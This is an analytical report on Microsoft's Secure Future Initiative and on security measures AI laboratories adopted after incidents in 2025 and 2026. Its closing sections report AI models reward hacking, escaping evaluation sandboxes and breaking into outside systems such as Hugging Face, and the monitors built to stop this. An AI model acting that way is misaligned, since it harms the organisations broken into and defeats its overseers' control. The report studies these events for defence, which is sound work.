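| Training completed | New security academy open to all staff | 99% of staff, two basic courses | 95% of staff, a course on AI-powered attacks | Over 99% of full-time staff, one basic course |
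| Phishing-resistant login | Enforced for production systems | 92% of staff productivity accounts | 99.6% of staff and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Signing keys | In protected hardware in the public and US government clouds | Consumer signing service also on confidential machines | About 95% of the enterprise signing machines moved too | – |
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in total | Another 560,000 | – |
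| Unused apps removed | 730,000 | – | Another 83,000 | 1.4 million |

The protected hardware is a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens without letting anyone copy out the signing key. A confidential machine keeps its memory encrypted while it runs, so an intruder elsewhere in the data centre can't simply read it.

Some rows look more consistent than they are. Microsoft counted logins differently in each report, so the figures from 92% to 99.97% do not form a single series. The training rates are for different courses. The reported number of engineers also varied within one day in November 2025, when Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) gave 35,000 and Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) gave 34,000.

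The reports also came out seven or eight months apart, although Practical 365 says that Microsoft had promised them every quarter.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having met their target, three as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress, 18 in all. Its summary does not give the total number of objectives. Ten had not made what Microsoft calls significant progress if there were still 28 in total, or eleven if there were 29. Assuming a total of 28, this group shrank from twelve in April 2025 to eleven in November and ten in July 2026. At least 25 objectives were still short of their target more than two years after Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, published his list in May 2024.

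It is also unclear what counts as reaching a target. Bell had set 18 targets of 100%, but four months later Microsoft wrote that in many cases it would never reach 100%, because the systems that a standard covers keep changing. That is a fair description of a large company's systems, but it leaves Microsoft to decide when an objective is finished. Microsoft also warns in its list of objectives that they may change over time.

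### Effort, coverage and outcomes

Microsoft's figures for the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) measure effort, coverage or outcomes. Effort is what the company put in, such as engineers' time. Coverage is the share of people or systems that follow a rule. Outcomes are the results SFI is meant to improve, such as how often attackers succeed and how quickly they are caught.

The 34,000 engineers are the best-known measure of effort. Microsoft adds up part-time work to get this number, but the 2024 report doesn't explain how, or say how many of these people worked on security before SFI began. Training rates, the $17 million Microsoft paid for vulnerability reports, and its more than 350 detections (automatic alarms for suspicious activity) also measure effort. The number of detections doesn't show whether Microsoft would now notice an intruder before a customer does, which it failed to do in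 2023.

Coverage figures are more useful, because a control usually works only where a company has installed it. At 92% coverage, 8,000 of every 100,000 accounts still lack phishing-resistant login, while at 99.97%, 30 of every 100,000 user and device pairs lack it. An attacker may need only one of these gaps, so closing the last few per cent is worth a lot of work.

Removing old tenants and apps also reduces the attack surface, but a count doesn't show how dangerous they were or how many are left. The app count also grew oddly fast. Microsoft reported removing 730,000 apps in 2024 and a further 83,000 in November 2025, for a total of 813,000. To reach the July 2026 figure, it either removed about 590,000 more, left some out of the earlier reports, or changed how it counts.

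Of the results Microsoft reports, repair speed comes closest to measuring an outcome. In November 2023 Smith promised to halve the time Microsoft took to deal with cloud vulnerabilities. Microsoft later reported only the share of cases that met a shorter time limit, which was 73% in April 2025 and 72% in November. It had widened the programme in the meantime, so keeping the share steady may be an achievement. But more than a quarter of cases still missed the limit, and the percentages don't show whether the average time halved. In 2024 Microsoft found that the most common cause of delay was getting a finished repair into the running service. This finding is useful because training engineers to write safer code would not reduce that delay.

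Microsoft also reports that engineers' sentiment about security rose by nine points between February 2024 and November 2025. This is its only direct measure of culture, but the summary doesn't include the question, the scale or the starting score. People may answer more positively once security counts in their performance reviews.

By 2026 Microsoft was using AI to look for weaknesses that arise when several small faults combine. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the company's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. So the system raises few false alarms, which matters because engineers stop reading the findings of a tool that is usually wrong. But the percentage doesn't measure how many weaknesses the system missed.

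Smith had told Congress that an outside party would independently assess Microsoft's progress for the pay rule. Yet neither the 2024 report nor the summaries of the later three name an outside auditor for any of these figures. Customers can check whether they now get audit logs, and anyone can read the vulnerabilities that Microsoft publishes, which since 2024 have included critical cloud flaws that need no action from customers. But nobody outside Microsoft can verify its counts of logins or engineers. According to the Practical 365 article, it was difficult to tell from the outside whether SFI was working.

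### How the work compares with the CSRB's advice

The September 2024 report ends with a list of the CSRB's 25 recommendations. Microsoft considered 17 of them relevant to itself or to cloud providers in general. It marked two as complete and 13 as in progress, and said it was eager to collaborate on the other two, which concern notifying victims.

The technical work can be compared with the controls that the CSRB had found at Microsoft's competitors.

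| Control | What Microsoft has reported |
|---|---|
| Automatic key rotation | Complete by September 2024 in the public and US government clouds |
| Isolated storage for keys | Protected hardware by September 2024, and confidential machines for most signing by November 2025 |
| A record of tokens issued | "High coverage for critical tokens" in November 2025, with no percentage |
| Separate keys for separate uses | In place for "many key types" by November 2025, with no percentage |
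| A hidden mark in genuine tokens | Forgery checks that use proprietary data in tokens, in limited use in September 2024 |
| Fuller logs | Two years of security records for the signing systems |

Microsoft also moved its services to one shared library for checking tokens, because faulty checks had let a consumer key open organisations' mailboxes. The library checked 73% of the enterprise tokens for Microsoft's own apps in September 2024 and more than 94% by November 2025. Microsoft also stopped requiring customers to have a premium licence for its audit logs and extended the free storage period from 90 to 180 days.

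Microsoft is clearest about key rotation and storage, which the CSRB had criticised most openly. It is vaguest about the record of tokens issued, which is probably the best single control. This matters because Microsoft still didn't know how Storm-0558 got the key, so it couldn't be sure of preventing another theft. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* noted in September 2024 that the investigation was continuing, and in April 2025 Microsoft was still writing about routes it suspected the group had used.

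The two recommendations on leadership, which call for a plan with timelines and a lower priority for new features, are harder to mark as complete. Microsoft listed three recommendations on its security culture, by number only, and marked two of them complete. If the two leadership recommendations are among those three, as their subject suggests, Microsoft marked at least one of them complete.

Microsoft cites as evidence its pages on culture and governance, which describe the training, the reviews, the pay rule and the council. The pages give no dates for finishing the work and don't mention any feature that Microsoft delayed or dropped. Microsoft later set one deadline, 2029, for moving critical products to encryption that quantum computers can't break, but that goal has little to do with the failures of 2023.

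### Whether SFI held back any features

The CSRB asked Microsoft's leaders only to consider giving features lower priority, so they could have considered and rejected the idea and still called the recommendation complete. Nadella's rule for trade-offs went further on paper, but it applies only when somebody notices a conflict. Lowering the priority of features across the company would have freed engineers to look for problems nobody had noticed yet.

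Neither the 2024 report nor the later summaries describe a company-wide pause or name a product that Microsoft held back, though individual teams may have delayed features for security reasons that these documents don't mention. The proxy statement suggests that the directors didn't want a general slowdown. They scored Nadella at 150% for product and strategy in fiscal 2024 and praised the "incredible vision, agility, and speed" behind new products such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The same passage credits him with reaffirming security as the top priority, so an executive could reasonably conclude that the board expected both speed and security.

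In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Paul Thurrott, a journalist who also covered the 2002 halt, rejected Microsoft's claim that SFI was the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. He argued that SFI, unlike Trustworthy Computing, had not stopped development of the company's core software. He also pointed out that Microsoft was marketing SFI during a "mad rush to spread AI everywhere", though he thought the company seemed sincere about doing better.

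Microsoft has the better case if size is measured by labour. The equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months is about 31,000 years of work, more than 20 times the roughly 1,400 years spent on the Windows halt. SFI also lasted much longer and works on systems that customers use every day, whereas the halt mostly protected a product not yet on sale.

Thurrott is right about what Microsoft gave up, because the 2002 halt took nearly the whole Windows team off new features. In 2024 Microsoft had more than 100,000 engineers, designers and product managers, so SFI took at most about a third of their time and left the rest for new products. Microsoft is rich enough to hire 34,000 engineers for SFI without delaying any product. Finding out whether SFI changed what people do when security conflicts with a release date would require a list of the releases it delayed.

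## What outsiders have found at Microsoft since 2024

Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature, on 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella had told employees to put security first. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to ship it with a new line of laptops on 18 June, turned on by default.

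Researchers soon got an early version of Recall running. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that it kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database, which any program running under the user's account could read. Malware that already stole saved passwords could have taken months of private messages as well. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a small program that copied the data. On 7 June Microsoft promised to leave Recall off unless users turned it on, and to keep the database encrypted until they verified their identity by face, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June, the day Brad Smith testified to Congress, Microsoft pulled Recall from the launch. Testers got a redesigned version that November, and the general release began in April 2025.

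So Microsoft did launch without a prominent feature for the sake of security, but it did so after outsiders had embarrassed it. Under the SDL, a product team is supposed to list likely attacks before it writes the code, and malware reading the database should have been near the top of that list. Perhaps nobody at Microsoft raised it, or somebody did and lost the argument. The design must also have been older than Nadella's memo, so the delay is better evidence of whether Microsoft followed his rule than the original flaw is.

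### Old weaknesses that surfaced under SFI

Most of the other cases need two dates, because Microsoft often created a weakness years before anyone found it.

The Russian group Midnight Blizzard began its attack in late November 2023, about three weeks after Microsoft launched SFI. Microsoft (2024) detected the intrusion on 12 January and disclosed it a week later. In its guidance for other companies' defenders, Microsoft (2024) described how the group had reached executives' email:

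1. It tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly and from home internet addresses, to avoid setting off alarms. It got into an account in an old test tenant that had no multifactor authentication.
2. It used this access to take over an old test application that had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. It created more applications, and a new user account to approve them.
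4. It used the test application to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes in Exchange Online.

Midnight Blizzard read email belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how a test account could have access to executives' email. Microsoft had explained how in guidance published four days earlier, but not why a test application still had that access.

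Microsoft replied that the attack had not exploited a vulnerability in its products, and that a team setting up the same tenant today would have to use multifactor authentication. That answer is fair for new tenants, but the requirement had not protected old ones. Microsoft also promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even if this disrupted its business. The intrusion is weak evidence against SFI because the program had barely started, but it is good evidence that the later removal of millions of unused tenants was worthwhile.

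A flaw that the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported in July 2025 is harder to excuse. It affected Entra ID, the service that handles logins for organisations using Microsoft's cloud. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that Microsoft's services used "Actor tokens" to act for a user when contacting one another. Exchange, for example, would get a signed Actor token and put it inside a second token that named the user. The second token was unsigned, so Exchange could name any user in it.

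An old interface called Azure AD Graph accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema took a token from his own test tenant and changed the tenant number. He expected a refusal, but got only an error that the user didn't exist. When he entered the number of a real user in another of his test tenants, he got that user's data.

An attacker would have needed the victim's tenant number, which is public, and one user's internal number. Microsoft issues user numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess one in minutes or hours. Guest accounts made this even quicker, because a guest's record contains their user number from their home tenant. An intruder could use these records to move from tenant to tenant with two requests each. While impersonating an ordinary user, the attacker could look up an administrator, then impersonate the administrator and take over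 the tenant. Reading data this way left no record the victim could see, but changing anything usually did.

Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide in three days and told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse. Customers couldn't check this. Practical 365 pointed out that the flaw, which got the maximum severity score of 10.0, had gone undetected throughout SFI.

The design was old, and Mollema thinks parts of it came from Microsoft's consumer accounts. But identity was the part of Microsoft that SFI most needed to repair, and the error resembled the faulty token check that had let Storm-0558 into organisations' mailboxes. The flaw also shows the limit of SFI's coverage figures. Even if Microsoft's shared library checks nearly all the tokens for its own apps, one old interface outside the library could still give an attacker access to every tenant.

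### Patches and defaults

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in old code in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. The attacks affected copies that customers ran on their own servers, not Microsoft's cloud version. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Microsoft issued patches on 8 July, but they were flawed and attackers found a way round them. On 18 July Eye Security, a Dutch firm, noticed a wave of break-ins, and Microsoft began releasing emergency fixes two days later.

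The intruders also stole the servers' machine keys, which SharePoint uses to verify data it produced. They could use these keys to get back in even after the owner installed the patch, so owners had to replace the keys too. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and acknowledged that its first patch was incomplete.

The original flaws may be weak evidence about SFI, but Microsoft wrote the inadequate patch more than a year after Nadella's memo. SFI's figures on repair speed wouldn't show this kind of failure, because they cover only the cloud and these were customers' own servers. A team judged on speed can also meet its deadline with a patch that doesn't work.

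In a letter of 10 September 2025, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence", according to Reuters' *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025). His complaint concerned a default setting. His main example was the 2024 ransomware attack on the hospital company Ascension, in which hackers took millions of patients' records, according to his office's *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*.

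Wyden blamed a technique called Kerberoasting. An intruder with any ordinary login on a company's network asks for a ticket to a service, such as a database. Windows encrypts part of the ticket with a key made from the service account's password. The intruder copies the ticket to his own computer and tries passwords until one decrypts it. Windows still allowed an old form of encryption called RC4, which makes each guess quick to test. Wyden noted that a September 2024 guide, which US agencies helped issue, listed Kerberoasting first among the threats to Microsoft's system for managing company networks.

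Microsoft replied that RC4 accounted for less than 0.1% of traffic and that the company discouraged its use, but that disabling it completely could break customers' systems. According to App Developer Magazine, Microsoft planned to turn RC4 off by default in some Windows products from early 2026.

This is a nearly pure test of Nadella's rule, because the safer choice meant ending support for old technology. Microsoft eventually made that choice, though the danger had been known for years. The 0.1% figure weakens Microsoft's case for waiting, since few customers would have lost anything, but the case is stronger if those few were running equipment they couldn't easily replace.

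The FTC doesn't appear to have answered Wyden publicly. It was already investigating Microsoft over competition, and Fortune (2024) reported that part of that investigation covered Entra ID. In February 2026 the agency was questioning rivals about Microsoft's licensing, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). In July, *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026) still described the investigation as being about whether Microsoft locks customers in. The investigation could end in a heavy penalty without settling whether Microsoft's defaults were negligent.

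### Warnings from inside the company

The ProPublica article that Representative Magaziner quoted at the June 2024 hearing centred on Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer. Harris said that in 2016 he had found a weakness in a Microsoft login product. An intruder who stole a signing key from a customer's own server could forge logins to the customer's cloud services. He spent years asking for a fix, but he said managers feared that admitting the problem would endanger a large government contract. He left in August 2020, and within months it emerged that Russian hackers had used the weakness in the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Microsoft told ProPublica that several teams had reviewed the issue and that its assessment had matched the industry's consensus.

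These events ended three years before SFI began, so they show what the programme had to change. In its next major investigation of Microsoft, in July 2025, ProPublica reported that engineers in China were still helping to maintain the US Defense Department's computer systems with minimal supervision. People with security clearances, known as digital escorts, carried out the engineers' instructions but often lacked the skill to judge them. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Several people involved said they had warned Microsoft about the risk.

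Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the arrangement, answered that safeguards such as audit logs could reveal problems. Microsoft also said it had told the government about the practice. But the security plan it had given the Defense Department did not mention China or foreign engineers, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

Within three days of the first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department cloud systems, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon later sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had done harm, then banned its suppliers from using staff in China on Pentagon systems.

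ProPublica reported a risk, not a known theft. The arrangement dated back about a decade, to when Microsoft was trying to win the government's cloud business. Its age doesn't excuse it the way age partly excuses the Entra flaw, which nobody knew about. Managers knew about the escorts and kept using them, including for more than a year after Nadella's memo. Microsoft ended the arrangement quickly, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

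In August 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China had also been maintaining the version of SharePoint that hackers had just attacked. Microsoft replied that a US-based engineer supervised the team and that the company was already moving the work elsewhere. ProPublica pointed out that Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, which would make it hard for staff there to refuse a request. No public evidence connects these engineers to the attacks.

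Federal reviewers also had trouble getting information from Microsoft. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, spent years examining GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. According to ProPublica, in late 2024 FedRAMP's evaluators reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" because Microsoft had not supplied proper documentation. FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, with a kind of "buyer beware" notice, according to an article quoted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026).

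This is perhaps the closest thing to an outside assessment of Microsoft's security during SFI. It shows that trained reviewers couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, not that it was insecure. ProPublica also found a possible conflict of interest, because cloud companies hire the firms that help the government vet them. The independent assessor that Smith promised Congress could face the same conflict if Microsoft chose and paid it.

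### Two failures in November 2026

Microsoft's latest login problem came from a recent change rather than old code. On 23 July 2026, more than two years after widening SFI, Microsoft introduced a vulnerability into Entra Connect Health, a service that lets administrators monitor their organisation's login systems. The vulnerability went unnoticed until 9 November. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reported that intruders had used it to read the email addresses of customers' technical contacts, along with details of their settings.

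Microsoft fixed the flaw on 19 November. It told affected customers that the intruders had not obtained passwords, tokens or keys and that it had found no unauthorised changes. The intruders could still use the stolen details for phishing, since an administrator is more likely to believe a message that describes her systems correctly. The damage looks much smaller than in 2023, but this is the most useful of the Entra cases as evidence of Microsoft's current habits, because the code was new and had supposedly gone through SFI's checks.

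On 17 November an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a free toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explained that the added code ran whenever Python started, even if the programmer never used the toolkit. The code collected passwords and keys. It also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, so the attacker might still have had a working token after a victim changed every password.

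PyPI blocked the first malicious version after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded the second two minutes later, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads of the two versions, based on the toolkit's usual traffic. Microsoft closed the project's source code repository as a precaution and told anyone who had installed either version to rebuild their systems and replace every key. The Finnish trade publication ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that attackers had used another Microsoft Python package, Durable Task, to spread malware in May.

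Someone published software under Microsoft's name twice in just over half an hour, so SFI's proof-of-presence check either didn't cover this route or failed. The attack in May makes this worse because Microsoft had six months' warning that its Python packages were a target.

### Better signs than a tally of incidents

As with the early bulletin counts, more searching finds more flaws, so these cases alone don't show that SFI has failed. Suppose Microsoft removes a third of the flaws in its services while researchers double the share they find. The number of reported flaws then rises by a third, although the services have become safer. Microsoft also pays researchers for vulnerability reports, so taking security more seriously can itself raise the count.

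A tally of incidents also mixes attacks on Microsoft with attacks on its customers. In October 2026 Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it links to China, had used an AI-driven tool to help it try to log in to more than 2,250 customers' tenants, at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Microsoft said the group had not breached its own systems or exploited a flaw in its products (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*). The group guessed passwords and misused applications much as Midnight Blizzard had done, but most of its attempts failed. If AI tools make such attacks easier, the number of incidents at a company could rise even as its security improves.

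A more useful question is who notices the problem. In 2023 it was the State Department.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | About seven weeks after the attack began |
| Recall | Outside researchers | Within weeks of the announcement, before release |
| Entra ID tokens | An outside researcher | Unknown, probably years |
| SharePoint | An outside security firm | 11 days after the first attempts that Microsoft later found |
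| Entra Connect Health | Unclear | Three and a half months after Microsoft introduced the flaw |
| Agent Framework | Outside security firms and PyPI | 31 minutes for the first version |

Microsoft was clearly the first to find the problem in only one of the six cases. The table is somewhat unfair to the company, because flaws that its own staff find and fix quietly never become public cases. That defense is stronger for the Entra flaws than for SharePoint, where attackers were already breaking in. Midnight Blizzard is the encouraging case, because Microsoft's staff found skilled intruders by searching audit logs, much as the State Department had done.

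Another sign is how quickly a company corrects its public mistakes. In January 2024 Microsoft said it had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached source code. Seven weeks later Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used stolen information to access some source code repositories, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company was still trying to remove the intruders. Microsoft had taken much longer, six months, to correct its blog post on Storm-0558. The law may partly explain the faster correction, because Microsoft also had to keep investors informed. Redmond Channel Partner (2024) noted that the company amended its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission the same day.

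Microsoft's later disclosure record is mixed. It published a formal notice of Mollema's flaw seven weeks after fixing it, even though customers had nothing to install. It also notified customers about a flaw in Entra Connect Health, but an administrator who received the message complained that there was no public advisory. Microsoft had not disclosed how many tenants that flaw affected.

Delayed launches are probably the best sign of all, because the company gives up something it wanted. Recall is the only clear example here, and outsiders forced that delay. Evidence that Microsoft's own reviewers had stopped a feature before anyone outside knew about it would be more convincing. Companies normally keep such decisions private, but Microsoft could publish how many it makes each year without naming the features.

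## What AI laboratories changed after security incidents of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some details about work they stopped for security reasons, including what they stopped, for how long, and sometimes what had to happen before it resumed. Microsoft doesn't publish how often it holds back a product for that reason.

The laboratories' leadership moves had two aims. One was to protect their assets, mainly model weights and the unpublished methods for making them, from thieves and spies. The other was to control how the models behaved, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had got into other organisations' systems. Most of the moves in 2025 concerned assets, and most of those after July 2026 concerned the models' behaviour.

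### Guarding the weights in 2025

Anthropic announced stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). It was responding to test results rather than a theft. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological and other weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the next level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic applied ASL-3 before settling the question. Its written policy commits it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without matching safeguards, so a test result could block a release before anything had gone wrong.

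Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, several of which changed daily work. To access model weights, an employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. Laptops block software that isn't on an approved list, and some code changes need extra reviews.

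A more experimental control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need almost twelve days at one megabyte a second, which is long enough that someone might notice. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary.

ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminals, activists and ordinary insiders, but not state-backed groups that specifically target Anthropic. Aurora and Storm-0558 would both have been outside its scope. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company also excluded more kinds of insider on 14 May, eight days before the announcement, and called this a minor revision. Narrowing a standard just before having to meet it looks bad, though Anthropic did publish the change.

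About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that the standard called for. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, but Anthropic's report doesn't include an outside assessment of the finished controls.

ASL-3 also required filters to stop the model from helping anyone build biological weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that these filters had not run on its contractors' chats for the first eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Google's lasting exceptions to BeyondCorp were a similar weakness.

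The evidence on OpenAI in 2025 is weaker because it comes mainly from one Financial Times article of July 2025, which relied on unnamed people close to the company and was repeated by other outlets. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions stricter staff vetting, and McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes fingerprint scanners and computers that are never connected to the internet.

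For employees, the biggest change was probably "information tenting", under which only people formally admitted to a project could discuss it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The measures don't fit the alleged trigger very well, because DeepSeek was accused of training its model on ChatGPT's answers, which anyone can collect by using ChatGPT. Fingerprint scanners at the office would not have prevented that. The measures make more sense as protection for unpublished research.

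### Anthropic's two freezes of April 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers also left model training for a while to work on safeguards and security. The move came more than three months before the company knew that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as news in late August, after those incidents.

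The initiative came from Anthropic's security team, which had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using far more AI agents, and teams were adding infrastructure quickly. The security work took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

This is the closest any AI laboratory has come to Microsoft's 2002 halt, though Anthropic gave each team exit criteria instead of a fixed number of weeks. Most teams had met theirs by early summer. Anthropic calls the criteria strict but didn't publish them, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to meet.

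Engineers reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. They made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, which applies zero trust to software as well as staff. They also set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which hinders both a thief copying weights and an agent trying to reach the internet.

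The other freeze was about conduct. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A set of tasks and its scoring rules are together called an environment. In a badly built environment, the model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and it can then start cheating on other work. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of this.

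By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. So it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while owners tested and repaired their environments. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments during the freeze.

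Anthropic later tested the value of such checks by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

None of the earlier cases of changed security practice included an experiment like this. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of the freeze, however, because the model trained on a high concentration of bad environments and another AI model simulated everything it did to the outside world. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

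### The incidents that came to light in July

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests in a misconfigured outside environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. OpenAI also reported incidents with its models in tests run by the institute and by Irregular, a security testing firm.

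Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, the month its security drive began, and nobody noticed it for about three months. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour. OpenAI conceded that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

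Both companies had monitored evaluations less thoroughly than other uses of their models, such as internal coding agents. This gap is risky in cyber evaluations, because testers remove the model's safeguards and then ask it to carry out attacks.

The sequence also gives leaders a good reason to disclose incidents publicly. Google said in 2010 that it had disclosed Aurora partly to warn others. In 2026, OpenAI's warning led a competitor to find incidents it had missed for months.

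### What Anthropic stopped after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. During the pause it built an automatic monitor that watches for a model trying to escape from its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. A search of recent internal evaluations found configuration mistakes that models had used, but no further break-ins.

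Higher-risk RL environments also stopped for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by 31 August with a similar monitor, but some environments still needed manual review.

Anthropic also wrote rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to go looking outside the permitted area.
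- Instructions tell the model what it should not do, such as access the internet. They don't claim that it has no internet access.
- A monitor watches each test as it runs and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

The rule on instructions comes directly from the July incidents. Testers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

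Anthropic describes the incidents as a failure of operational security, but it also writes in the same post that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". Both statements can be true, since the mistake happened in another organisation's test environment. But Anthropic had supplied the models without their usual safeguards and had not made sure anyone was watching them. It had defined what it needed to secure too narrowly, and the new rules for testers correct that.

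### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the incident (OpenAI, 2026). It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

An unreleased model called Astra gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week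 pause in RL training of the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was also on hold.

It isn't entirely clear what caused the August measures. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The Preparedness Framework may have mattered as much as either event, since, according to Fortune, it already committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the critical level. Fortune also reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

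Researchers now have to isolate any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

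This is a better rule than most of those in the Microsoft and Google cases, because it calls for a pause when people are unsure. Microsoft's staff left an old signing key alone because they were unsure about rotating it. "Expected" is weak wording, though, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often anyone has paused work under the rule. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and it wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

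The large run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI formally classed Astra as critical. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Microsoft's record has no clear case of the company delaying a release because of its own tests before outsiders had found a flaw in it. However, the Hugging Face break-in had probably made OpenAI's caution easier to justify.

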